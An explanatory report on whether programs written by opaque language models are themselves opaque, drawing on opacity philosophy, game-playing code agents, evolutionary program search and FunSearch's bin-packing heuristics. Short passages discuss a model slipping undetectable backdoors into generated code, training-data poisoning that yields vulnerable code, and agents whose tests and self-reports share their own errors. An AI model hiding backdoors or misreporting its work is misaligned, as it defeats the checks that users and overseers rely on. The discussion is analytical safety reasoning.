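# Whether Code Written by an Opaque Language Model Inherits the Model's Opacity

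## Language models, the programs they write, and two kinds of opacity

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Because source code is text, a language model can also write computer programs, and people now use such programs in games, scheduling, commercial software and mathematics. Nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at what it writes, but a programmer can read, run and test the programs it produces. Whether the difficulty of understanding the model carries over to the program depends a good deal on what "carries over" means.

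### Why researchers call language models opaque

A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a list of rules written by a programmer. The model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm changes them little by little until the model performs well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training, while the particular behaviours emerge from billions of adjusted connections. Each weight plays a small part in many outputs, and no comment beside it records what it is for. Anthropic's model, Claude, converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers before it produces words in reply, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes those lists as hard to decode. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI laboratory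 now has a team working out what its own AI is doing.

Language models can sometimes tell what a small network does from its weights, so the common remark that nobody can read weights needs some qualification. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small network and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra correctly answered Breakout without using tools. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do the same kind of task. But Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that the network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and that its first layer connected directly to the squares of the game board, so a person could guess most of the games from a picture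 made with three lines of Python. A language model has billions of weights and no such labels on its inner parts.

Cammarata is more hopeful about large models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Even if that is right, it does not yet explain why a model wrote a particular line of code. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have moved away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards nearer-term safety work. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer cannot fully explain their code either. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes the written reasoning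 a less complete record of how it reached an answer.

### Playing the game, or writing the player

A language model can choose actions itself or write a program that chooses them, and games show the difference well. A game-playing agent needs a policy, which *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) defines as a mapping from what the agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes "model as policy", where the model chooses the actions during play, from "code as policy", where the model writes a program between attempts and the program then chooses the actions without calling the model that wrote it.

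Take Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards food and loses on hitting a wall or the snake's own body. With the model as policy, every turn comes out of a fresh computation over the weights. With code as policy, every turn comes out of a fixed text. Qiu and colleagues write such a program as

$$(a_t, m_{t+1}) = \pi_k(o_t, m_t)$$

where π_k is the k-th version of the code, o_t is the latest image of the screen, m_t is whatever the program has stored from earlier images, and a_t is the action it returns. Submitting a version freezes it, so nothing the model does afterwards can alter the policy during that attempt. Suppose the snake crashes. The cause may be a wrong estimate of where its head is, an unsafe rule for turning, or a turn that came too late. In a program these are separate pieces of text, and someone can inspect and change each one. In a model they are all somewhere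 in the weights.

The arrangement works well enough to matter in practice. Across 170 game tasks, the programs in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues reached 47.80% average progress, against 30.90% for a model playing directly. The comparison is uneven because a model with 27 billion weights wrote the programs, which were scored on the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the direct player had 2 billion weights and one three-minute attempt. But the programs also beat the larger model playing directly on 20 of a subset of 31 tasks. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, also used language models to write and refine Python programs that play Atari games.

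The artifact is the finished program, which runs without the model that wrote it. The generator is the language model together with any search procedure around it. The programs of Qiu and colleagues could call image-processing libraries and fixed visual services, and a reader cannot tell from the program alone what happens inside a service it calls.

### How a search loop produces a program

A model may write a program in one go, but often the generator includes a loop called evolutionary program search. In this loop, the model proposes many programs, a component called the evaluator automatically runs and scores them, and the scores determine which ones are kept. Here is an invented run for Snake.

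1. *Propose.* The loop starts from a simple program that always heads for the food. It puts this program and its score, an average of 6 pieces of food per game, into a prompt, and the model returns a version that first checks whether the next square is free.
2. *Run.* The evaluator plays the new version on fifty fixed boards.
3. *Score.* The new version averages 11.
4. *Keep.* Because 11 is more than 6, the loop stores the new version as a parent for later proposals. Had the program crashed, the loop would have dropped it.
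5. *Repeat.* The next proposal changes a single constant from 0.5 to 0.82 and averages 11.4, so the loop keeps that too. After a hundred rounds, the best program found is the artifact.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a family of more elaborate systems, including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that store many programs at once and draw on the good ones for new prompts. The simpler loop in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) makes one model call per round, has no database of past programs, and fits in a single Python script.

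Such a search does leave a record. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 complete runs of 100 rounds each, including every program, prompt, score and parent. The line of descent from the starting program to the winner was typically 4 edits long for competitive programming problems and 6 for mathematical ones, short enough for anyone to read through. But the record shows only what changed and whether the score rose. It doesn't explain why the model proposed a change, which depends on its weights, or why the change helped, which the search never has to establish.

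### Process opacity and artifact opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into the discussion of computer simulations. The concern there was that a computation has more relevant steps than a human can follow, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) recount in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. His later definition, quoted in full by Durán and Formanek (2018) in *Grounds for trust*, is more general. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not come to know them, given the kind of being the person is. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that this impossibility is practical, not logical, because it depends on limited time, money and computing power.

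Opacity is defined relative to a person. Durán and Formanek give the example of a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows how the processor works. Its execution is not at all opaque to that person, though it would be to most people. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to whether the person who has to make a decision, or answer for it, can survey the steps in time.

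Opacity also belongs to a particular process, and a generated program involves two, its generation and its execution. Much of the confusion about code from language models comes from failing to distinguish them. This report uses "process opacity" to mean that nobody can follow the steps that produced the program, and "artifact opacity" to mean that nobody can predict or explain what the program does by studying its text.

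Philosophers of machine learning make a similar distinction for neural networks. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate "prediction opacity", ignorance of what patterns a trained network has encoded, from "learning opacity", ignorance of how its weights came to be what they are. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) contains the claim that the training of a network is transparent and only the trained network is opaque. This is compatible with learning opacity, despite seeming to contradict it, because the transparency is that of the training algorithm, which students can write out themselves. Someone can know the rule for updating weights without knowing why millions of updates produced the weights they did.

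The training procedure for a neural network is well understood, but nobody can read the network it produces. A program written by a language model can reverse this. If a model writes a ten-line function that adds up each customer's invoices, nobody can trace how the weights produced it, but any programmer can see what it does. The function has complete process opacity and no artifact opacity, so the first does not entail the second. Finding out whether a given program has both requires examining the program.

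### Readable and interpretable

The invoice function is an easy case because following its lines and understanding it come to nearly the same thing. They often do not. A program is readable if someone who knows the programming language can follow each line. It is interpretable if a person can correctly predict its behaviour and say why it works. Consider two lines, again invented, from a program that plays Snake:

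```python
value = 3.7 * free_cells - 0.82 * food_distance
move = "left" if value % 5 < 1.3 else "straight"
```

These lines are easy to read. The program weighs the number of free squares nearby against the distance to the food, divides the result by 5, and turns left if the remainder is below 1.3. A reader can work out any single move by hand. With eleven free squares, the snake goes straight when the food is five squares away, turns left when it is six away, and goes straight again when it is seven away. But the lines don't show why a remainder should have anything to do with staying alive. The reader cannot tell whether the snake will survive the next two hundred moves on a new board without running the program, and even a good score would not show why the rule worked. A rule that turns towards whichever side has more free squares is just as short, but anyone can say why it tends to help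 and describe a position in which it would fail.

A programmer can see from the name `free_cells` that the variable is supposed to count free squares, and can check whether it does. The features inside a trained network often lack even an informative name. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses what Humphreys later called "representational opacity", which means that the quantities a network constructs may have no clear meaning for experts in the field. The quantities in the two Snake lines do have clear meanings, but we still lack an explanation of why combining them in this way should give good play.

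Search is likely to leave numbers like these in a program. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, and in the mathematical tasks the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numerical constants as the starting program. A constant that was kept because it raised the score may have no other rationale. In *Towards Actionable Visualization*, Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026) describe code from language models in general as "often readable, but not reliably so", because legibility is a side effect of training on human examples and varies from one fragment to the next.

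### What "inherits the opacity" could mean

The claim that a program inherits its model's opacity can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- *Unpredictable behaviour.* Nobody can tell from the text what the program will do. This is artifact opacity, and the Snake lines suffer from it.
- *Unjustified belief.* Nobody is entitled to believe that the program is correct, because nobody can survey how it came about. Here "correct" means that it meets its specification, a formal or informal statement of what it is supposed to do.
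- *Lost reasons.* Nobody can recover why the program has the design it has. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes engineers in this position as having the "what", the code, without the "why", its derivation.

A sorting program can have one kind of opacity without the other. Its behaviour may be entirely predictable and its correctness certain, even though no one can ever recover the reason its author chose this method over five others.

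A simple test of whether a program inherits its model's opacity is to keep the program's text the same and change only where it came from. Suppose a person had typed the same characters, or a search that made random changes had arrived at them, without a language model. If the text would be no clearer, the obscurity belongs to the text, and the program has not inherited it from the model.

A program plainly does not inherit unpredictable behaviour from the model that wrote it. The remainder rule in the Snake program would be just as baffling if a student had written it. Comparing different kinds of artifact written by the same model also supports this. GPT-6 Astra writes ordinary programs, and Takehi and colleagues also had it write small game-playing networks directly as weights. A table of weights is much harder to follow than a page of Python.

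Language models may write obscure programs more often than people do; the test does not settle this. If they do, that would be a good reason to inspect their code more carefully, but it would not make any particular program more obscure.

Lost reasons are less straightforward, because a human author may be available to explain the code, even though human authorship does not make the text itself any clearer. Merino and colleagues argue that old human code may have become illegible over years of undocumented changes, but somebody once understood it, whereas generated code may never have been understood by anyone. One can ask the model for its reasons, and it may give good ones, but that does not show that they played any part in producing the design. However, many human programmers choose a constant by adjusting it until the result looks right, and code found by random search never had reasons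 behind it. The absence of a human author removes a possible source of explanation, but how much that matters depends on whether the author would have had reasons to give.

The remaining problem is unjustified belief, and whether it arises depends on the grounds for the belief. A change of author matters a great deal if people believe the results because they trust the author's competence and care, but it is hard to see why it should matter if the belief is based on what anyone can establish by examining and running the program. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers may justifiably believe the results of a computation that no human can survey, provided there are good grounds for thinking the process reliable, such as verification and a record of past successes. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar view about machine learning in astronomy, but only where other methods provide an independent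 check on the results.

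## The argument that a checked program needs no trusted author

People often accept a result from someone they have no reason to trust, provided they can check it themselves. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, bases a proposal for trustworthy AI on this. Its first example is mathematics. A reader who finds every step of a proof valid can believe the theorem, even if the mathematician who wrote the proof is careless or dishonest. By contrast, nothing in a chess move shows that it is good, so anyone who wants to rely on it must either trust the player who suggested it or play well enough to judge it.

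The post compares this with a distinction in the theory of computation, between problems whose solutions are easy to check once found and problems whose solutions may be very hard to check too. A completed sudoku is easy to check by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. Checking that a chess move is the best available requires considering the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, which is roughly the same work as finding the move.

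### The steps of the argument

Much of what people want from AI is more like the chess move than the proof.

1. Anyone who relies on the output of a large neural network must either verify the output or trust the network.
2. To trust the network, they must either examine the network itself or have confidence in the training that produced it.
3. For many useful outputs, people cannot verify the output, and both ways of coming to trust the network are hard.
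4. The network can instead write a program that produces the outputs.
5. If that program is interpretable, people can verify it without knowing anything about the network.
6. Someone who has verified the program can trust its outputs, including outputs they could never have verified one at a time.

People check the program that chooses the chess moves instead of checking each move. It doesn't matter how opaque the model's process for writing the program is, as long as people can fully understand the program itself.

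The sixth step depends heavily on what "verified" covers. Suppose a network writes a chess program that tries every sequence of moves up to a certain length and then counts the pieces. A reader can confirm from the code that the program will never overlook a forced checkmate within that length, but not that it will choose the best move. The code shows how the program chooses, but counting pieces is only a rough guide to who is winning.

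The post's main example is medical advice. A company could train a language model to give truthful advice and then pay people to try to trick it into recommending homeopathy, but they could not try every input or follow the computation inside the model. Alternatively, the company could have the model write an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions by applying explicit if-then rules. According to the post, such a program might be "interpretable by default", and people might be able to establish that no input would lead it to recommend homeopathy. If the program can recommend only the treatments named in its rules, someone can list those treatments and check whether homeopathy is among them.

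Experience with medical expert systems, which long predate language models, suggests that "interpretable by default" is too generous. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Anyone can follow that rule, but as Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program didn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Another rule attached the number 0.4 to the possibility that *E. coli* was causing a patient's meningitis. Clancey explains that such numbers generally combined probability with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment, though a reader would naturally take 0.4 for a probability alone. The order of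 MYCIN's questions often reflected only the order in which people had typed in the rules.

So MYCIN was readable but only partly interpretable. The homeopathy check would still have worked on it, because that check needs only a list of treatments, not the reasons for them. Checking that the tetracycline rule is *right* takes some pharmacology, which a physician could supply without asking who wrote the rule. A more modest version of the proposal therefore still holds. People can check some properties of a rule-based program from its text alone, but they need outside knowledge to check others.

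### Can anyone write such programs?

Several commenters on the post doubted that interpretable programs could do the tasks that matter. One objected that a model would itself need general, human-level intelligence to write an interpretable program that had it. The author agreed that this was obviously true, since any such problem reduces to writing a program that solves it. The author's purpose was to get systems that people can trust without first having to interpret a neural network, not to avoid building powerful AI. This seems a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the powerful model that writes the program is safe to run.

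Another commenter asked for a task on which an expert system is more robust than a fairly small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers, and guessed that no difficult task would qualify. The commenter argued that interesting tasks are full of edge cases. For example, a program that uses words like "brilliant" and "dull" to decide whether a film review is favourable will misread some sarcastic reviews. Transparency would help people understand such a mistake but wouldn't prevent it. The author had no example, but replied that expert systems had failed mainly because they took so much labour to build. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team of experts four years, whereas many language models working together might do a thousand years of engineering on a program in a weekend.

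That answers only half of the objection. A thousand years of engineering might well deal with the sarcastic reviewers, but it would add rules that people would all have to check, and a program good enough to use could then be too long to verify. But programs do not always perform worse than networks. The game-playing programs of Qiu and colleagues often did better than a larger model playing directly, though a game gives much clearer feedback than a film review does.

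A third commenter proposed a compromise in which a chess program combines an ordinary search through possible moves, which people understand, with a neural network that evaluates the positions the search reaches. Language models could also write a thousand short functions, each detecting one feature of a position, such as whether White still has both bishops or has three pawns in front of the king. With these features as inputs, the network could probably be smaller, leaving less to interpret. The author accepted that competitive programs would probably need some uninterpretable parts, at least in some fields. People could check the search and the features of such a program, but its evaluation of positions would still depend on a network that nobody has fully explained.

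### Does the failure of programs imply the failure of interpretability?

The most fundamental objection in the discussion was that intelligence may be too messy for any interpretable program to capture. Every example we have of intelligent behaviour comes from a brain or a trained network, none from an expert system. The author thought an interpretable system would probably be much harder to build, but replied, as in the post, that if no interpretable program can do the job of a chief executive, say, then nobody will ever fully interpret a neural network that does that job. Anyone who hopes to make AI safe by interpreting networks therefore cannot use this objection against having networks write programs.

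If no interpretable program can run companies, then no network that runs them can be completely interpreted. Suppose researchers did have a complete interpretation of such a network, good enough for a person to predict its decisions correctly and say why it makes them. They could write out the interpretation as a program, or they could keep the network, which is itself a program, and attach the interpretation as a very long comment. Either way, the result would be an interpretable program that runs companies.

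This reasoning is sound as long as the interpretation is complete and "interpretable" means the same thing for the program as for the network. But an incomplete interpretation can still be useful. Researchers might show that a diagnostic network ignores a patient's postcode, even if they don't know how it reaches a diagnosis. Nobody could turn that finding into a program that diagnoses patients. The absence of interpretable programs would therefore not rule out partial interpretations, which may be enough for some safety purposes.

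The conditional also gives the proposal only limited support. It concerns whether an interpretable program exists, and a program can exist without any model being able to find it, as the author acknowledged in the discussion. The conditional gives no reason to think that interpretable programs for difficult tasks do exist, so someone can accept it and still expect both approaches to fail.

The main point in the proposal's favour is that the converse is false. Perhaps nobody could ever interpret a particular network that has learned to sort lists, but any programmer can write a sorting program that is easy to interpret. Someone writing a new program can choose one that is easy to explain, while someone interpreting a network has to explain whatever training produced.

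### Faults that the checkers cannot find

One commenter asked how anybody would know that the model writing the program was safe. The author replied that in theory they would not need to know, for the same reason that a reader of a proof does not need to know whether the mathematician is honest. But the author conceded that in practice the model must be reasonably well aligned, meaning that its aims must be close enough to those of its users. At the very least, users must be able to get it to write code without hiding backdoors they cannot detect.

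According to the fifth step, people can verify the program without knowing anything about the network. With the concession added, they can do so only if their check would catch any fault that the network might have put there. Checking every step of a formal proof, which software can do mechanically, comes close to meeting this condition, but a programmer's reading of ten thousand lines does not. How much such a reader's approval is worth depends partly on whether the author was trying to hide something from the reader, and how good the author was at it.

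According to the post, this problem should be manageable, because writing software is a limited task that does not require a model to have lasting goals of its own. That may be right, but it is a claim about the model, so anyone who relies on it is no longer trusting the program solely on evidence from the program itself.

Programmers faced the same difficulty when all authors were human. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) quotes Thompson's suggestion, from his 1984 award lecture, that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote a piece of software than to trust a statement that it contains no Trojan horses. Chacón Sartori thinks that a language model has no malice and produces insecure code as a side effect of learning from insecure examples. But he adds that someone could deliberately corrupt a model's training data so that it writes vulnerable code whatever the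 user asks for. The model's lack of malice would not protect the user from such an attacker, whom the user has never heard of.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have a more general version of the view that checking can make the source irrelevant. Since Hans Reichenbach in 1938, they have distinguished the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. A chemist may get an idea from a dream without weakening the experiments that later confirm it. The philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. He argues that scientists can use a completely opaque network to make discoveries without losing any rigour, provided they do not also use it to justify those discoveries.

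One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities and also with algebraic ones, such as a number called the signature, and they suspected that the two kinds were connected without knowing how. A team trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, much too often for chance, so there was probably a connection to find. The researchers then measured which inputs had the greatest effect on the predictions. Three stood out, which together make up two quantities written λ and μ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the "natural slope",

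$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

where K is the knot and Re means the real part of a complex number. They conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature, constructed some awkward knots that violated it, revised the conjecture, and proved the revised version for all knots of the kind they were studying.

The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so the theorem would be just as secure if the 78% had been a fluke or the team had later found a mistake in the training data. The mathematicians used the network to decide where to look, and nobody needs to understand how it made its predictions to see that the theorem is true.

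Duede's conclusion has an important limit for generated programs. Opacity becomes a problem again when people treat the network's output itself as the claim that needs justifying. If a hospital acts on a network's diagnosis and nobody can explain why the network gave that one rather than another, there is reason to doubt that the decision is justified.

A program written by a language model can fall within this limit, because people can examine and test it, as they cannot a bare diagnosis. The justification for believing it correct can then come from the program itself. This holds even if a programmer uses the whole program, whereas the mathematicians took only a hint from their network and supplied the conjecture and the proof themselves. If nobody examines or tests the program, the model's opacity matters again. A company that installs a program because a good model wrote it is in the same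 position as the hospital. Someone who accepts a readable rule for packing items into bins only because it scored well in a search is also in that position, to a lesser extent.

### Does a program need someone who understands it?

So far the only concern has been whether a program is correct. Programmers also have to repair and change programs, and losing the author may matter much more for that work. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory and considered the program text secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the text corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to fit in a new requirement. Naur held that nobody could fully document this knowledge. To fit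 in a new requirement, a programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does, and he thought no rules could capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated text, extensive written discussion of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These additions would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler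 without this help, and about ten years on, the original structure was still visible but no longer did any good.

*Epistemological Debt* extends the idea to generated code and concludes that the problem is worse there. In Naur's cases, the theory was lost when the programmers left, but when a programmer accepts generated code without working out why it is right, no theory ever forms. Naur's advice for a program that had lost its programmers was to discard the text and have a new team solve the problem afresh, so that the team would develop a theory as it worked. A language model can now rewrite the program in minutes, but no team develops a theory in the process.

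The paper also describes how an existing theory can go out of date, using an invented payment service. An engineer designed the part that retries failed payments, including a check that recognises a repeated payment by its key. Over six months a model rewrites the code around her check. She approves each change, and every test passes. Then the service starts charging customers twice. She goes straight to her check and finds it working as she intended. But one of the changes moved where the program creates the key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment. The paper predicts that organisations relying heavily on generated code will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, though not longer to notice them. Nobody has yet tested this. The paper can cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin for its claim that people who let a model do the work fail to develop a theory.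 In that experiment, developers learning an unfamiliar programming library with AI help understood it less well. The paper offers no direct measurement of theories going out of date.

This weakens the argument from checking less than it might seem to, because Naur did not claim that a program without a theory is incorrect. He called such a program dead, but allowed that it may go on running and producing useful results. The argument from checking is only about the version of the program that somebody has checked, so if a model changes the program, people need to check it again. The engineer's tests passed because none of them covered a retry that arrived with a new key. With a test for that case, she would have found the fault without any theory of the new code.

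But she would have needed to know to write that test, and here Naur's objection has force. Somebody has to decide which facts about the world the program must account for, and the program's text doesn't determine which ones. A check can replace trust in the author only if someone understands the problem well enough to say what to check.

But that person need not be the author. Organisations still use and repair plenty of human-written code that has outlived everyone who understood it, as the compiler nearly did. Human authors cannot always explain their reasoning either. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

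People can also rebuild a theory they never had. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that when he joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, the tetracycline rule puzzled him. He knew what the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. Over the next few years he worked out the medical reasons behind the rules and the strategy implicit in their order, and by the autumn of 1979 he was designing a new system, Neomycin, that made the strategy explicit. This does not refute Naur's claim that reviving a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", because Clancey had colleagues who had helped to write the rules. It is only one case, but it suggests that Naur's claim has little practical importance. Maintainers nearly always have something besides the documentation, such as medical textbooks, users who can describe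 what they need, or the program itself, which they can run.

Being able to run the program helps considerably. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, describes how programmers and AI agents learn by writing a short piece of code, which he calls a probe, and running it to see the result. A maintainer can use the same method to test a guess about why a generated program does something, by checking whether the guess predicts what the program will do next. But Monperrus also points out that nobody can execute the goals or reasons behind a choice. Programmers have to put those into comments, which running the program does not check. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) is more optimistic about prose and argues, against Naur, that well-written natural language is a very effective way to convey a program's theory. That may be true when the writer has the theory,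 but when a model supplies the explanation, a maintainer still has to find out whether it fits the program.

Naur warned that a revived theory might differ from the original one and might not match the text. If generated code never had an original theory, the new one has nothing to differ from. It only has to fit the program and the world, and maintainers can test whether it does. Naur also warned that revival is "at best costly", which is no less true of generated code.

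### What the check has to be like

The argument applies to a program only if the check covers the property that matters, does not depend on the generator, and is practical to carry out.

A conclusive check of one property can make a program seem trustworthy in general, so it is easy to overestimate how much the check covers. The medical program that provably never recommends homeopathy might still recommend ten times the safe dose of a real drug. The chess program that never misses a short checkmate might lose every game to a player who avoids short checkmates. Both checks are conclusive, but the user needs a check of a different property.

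Independence means that the check should not rely on the model having been right. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, both can contain the same misreading, and the program will pass. Monperrus provides some evidence of how often this could happen. He traced the source of 2,999 edits that AI agents had made to test files. In 19.1% of them, the agent had used something it observed by running code, and in 32.7% it had drawn on code already in the project. The remaining 48.2% came from prior knowledge in the model's weights. These figures come from one researcher's projects, and a test written from prior knowledge may be good. But where that knowledge is mistaken, the test may share the mistake, and so may the agent's own report that its work is correct.

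Whether anyone checks a program depends on how much time and money the check takes. A language model can produce code far faster than a person can read it, so the time saved in writing a program doesn't make it easier to trust. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), Schliesser argues that as AI uses up the easier problems, the remaining answers will be harder and more expensive to check, because fewer people will understand the surrounding field. Machines could do some of the checking, but he notes that people would have to maintain those machines, which would also be opaque. This seems too pessimistic about mathematics, where a fairly small proof checker can verify an enormous proof, but it is plausible for work that only an expert can judge. People often omit even checks that take little effort. In the collection of projects that Monperrus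 studied, agents had written 41 entirely by themselves. His standing instructions to them included writing tests, but 33 of the 41 projects had no test suite at all.

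## Programs that can be read but not explained

Some of the best-known programs that language models have helped to write are only a few lines long, yet specialists have struggled to explain why they work. The most famous come from FunSearch, an evolutionary program search built at Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested this claim on two of FunSearch's programs and one from a later system, and could explain only one of the three from its code.

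### Packing one item at a time

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows what will come next. Assigning incoming jobs to machines in a data centre is much the same problem.

The usual solution is a heuristic, a rule that tends to work well but does not guarantee the best result. *First fit* puts the item into the first bin that has room. *Best fit* chooses the bin that would have the least space left over, and *worst fit* chooses the bin already in use that would have the most. Each rule can be written as a priority function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

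FunSearch looked for better priority functions. People wrote the rest of the packing program, and a language model called Codey rewrote only the function, starting from best fit. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found functions that clearly outperformed the standard rules. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far each rule exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins any packing would need. For 5,000 items, the excess was 3.98% for best fit and 0.68% for FunSearch's function. For 100,000 items, it was 3.79% and 0.03%.

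The disagreement over whether anyone can understand these functions depends partly on what "interpretable" means. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that their programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". This is a natural comparison for FunSearch's mathematical problems, where the alternative was a list of hundreds or thousands of vectors, but it is a low standard for a packing rule. Herrmann and Pallez count a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They ask whether anyone looking at one of these functions could have predicted that it would beat best fit. This test is stricter still, because a reader might predict every placement without foreseeing how many bins the whole sequence would need.

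### The heuristic that experts could explain

FunSearch produced the heuristic c12 for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The heuristic's score for a bin depends only on how much space would be left after adding the item.

| Space left over | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
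| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when three bins have 62, 75 and 90 units free and a fourth is empty. The item would leave 2 units in the first bin, which scores 4. It would leave 15 in the second, which scores 0.97, and 30 in the third and 90 in the fourth, which both score 0.99. So c12 puts the item in the first bin, as best fit would.

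Without that bin, best fit would choose the one with 75 units free, but c12 skips it because 0.97 is less than 0.99. It puts the item into whichever of the other two bins comes first in the list, which here is the one with 90 units free. The reason is easy to see, since no item is smaller than 20 and so nothing could fill the 15 units that best fit would leave, whereas a later item might fill the 30 units left in the bin c12 chose.

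c12 puts an item in a bin if the item would nearly fill it, and otherwise chooses a bin that would have enough space left to be useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed this strategy in several of FunSearch's functions. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler version that uses best fit when a bin would have less than 7 units left and otherwise uses first fit on bins that would have more than 21 units left. They ran both on 1,000 sequences of 500 items. The two programs needed the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sequences and never differed by more than one bin.

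Even so, parts of c12 could mislead a careful reader. The program never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left, because an empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the program could be removed without affecting anything. But the scores from 0.9 to 0.98 look like a graded preference, so a reader might look for a nonexistent reason why leaving 12 units scores slightly higher than leaving 9.

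The table also gives no sign that c12 does worse than best fit when there are fewer than about 90 items. Someone who understands the strategy can see why this might happen, since keeping bins open only helps if enough items arrive to fill them, but it took an experiment to find the threshold of about 90.

### The heuristic they had to experiment on

FunSearch's other heuristic, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, in which most sizes are near 40 and few are very small. It begins by giving each bin the score

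$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

where s is the size of the item, b is the free space in the bin and c is the capacity. For nearly all the sizes that occur, this score falls as the free space grows, so fuller bins score higher. The program then makes the score negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. If it stopped there, it would be easy to describe: use a perfect fit if there is one, and otherwise open a new bin.

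But there is one more step. The program subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list:

$$\text{priority}_i = g_i - g_{i-1}$$

Here g is the score after the sign change, and i is the bin's position in the list. The first bin has nothing before it, so it keeps its score.

Oddly, the order of the bins in the list can change where c14 puts an item. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives, and the list contains a bin with 60 units free, then one with 90, then an empty one. Their values of g are about −33.5, −5.3 and −4.1. After the subtraction, the priorities are −33.5, 28.2 and 1.2, so the item goes into the bin with 90 units free. Swapping the first two bins changes the priorities to −5.3 for the bin with 90 units free, −28.2 for the one with 60, and 29.4 for the empty bin, so c14 opens a new bin.

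Herrmann and Pallez write that c14 can't be interpreted from its code beyond this subtraction, so they turned to experiments. They guessed that c14 might resemble worst fit, because a bin gets a high priority when it is nearly empty or when the bin before it is nearly full. They fed 50,000 items to both heuristics and compared the decisions one by one. When neither heuristic opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used an existing one. In those cases, they found, worst fit would usually have left less than about 20 units of free space in the bin it chose.

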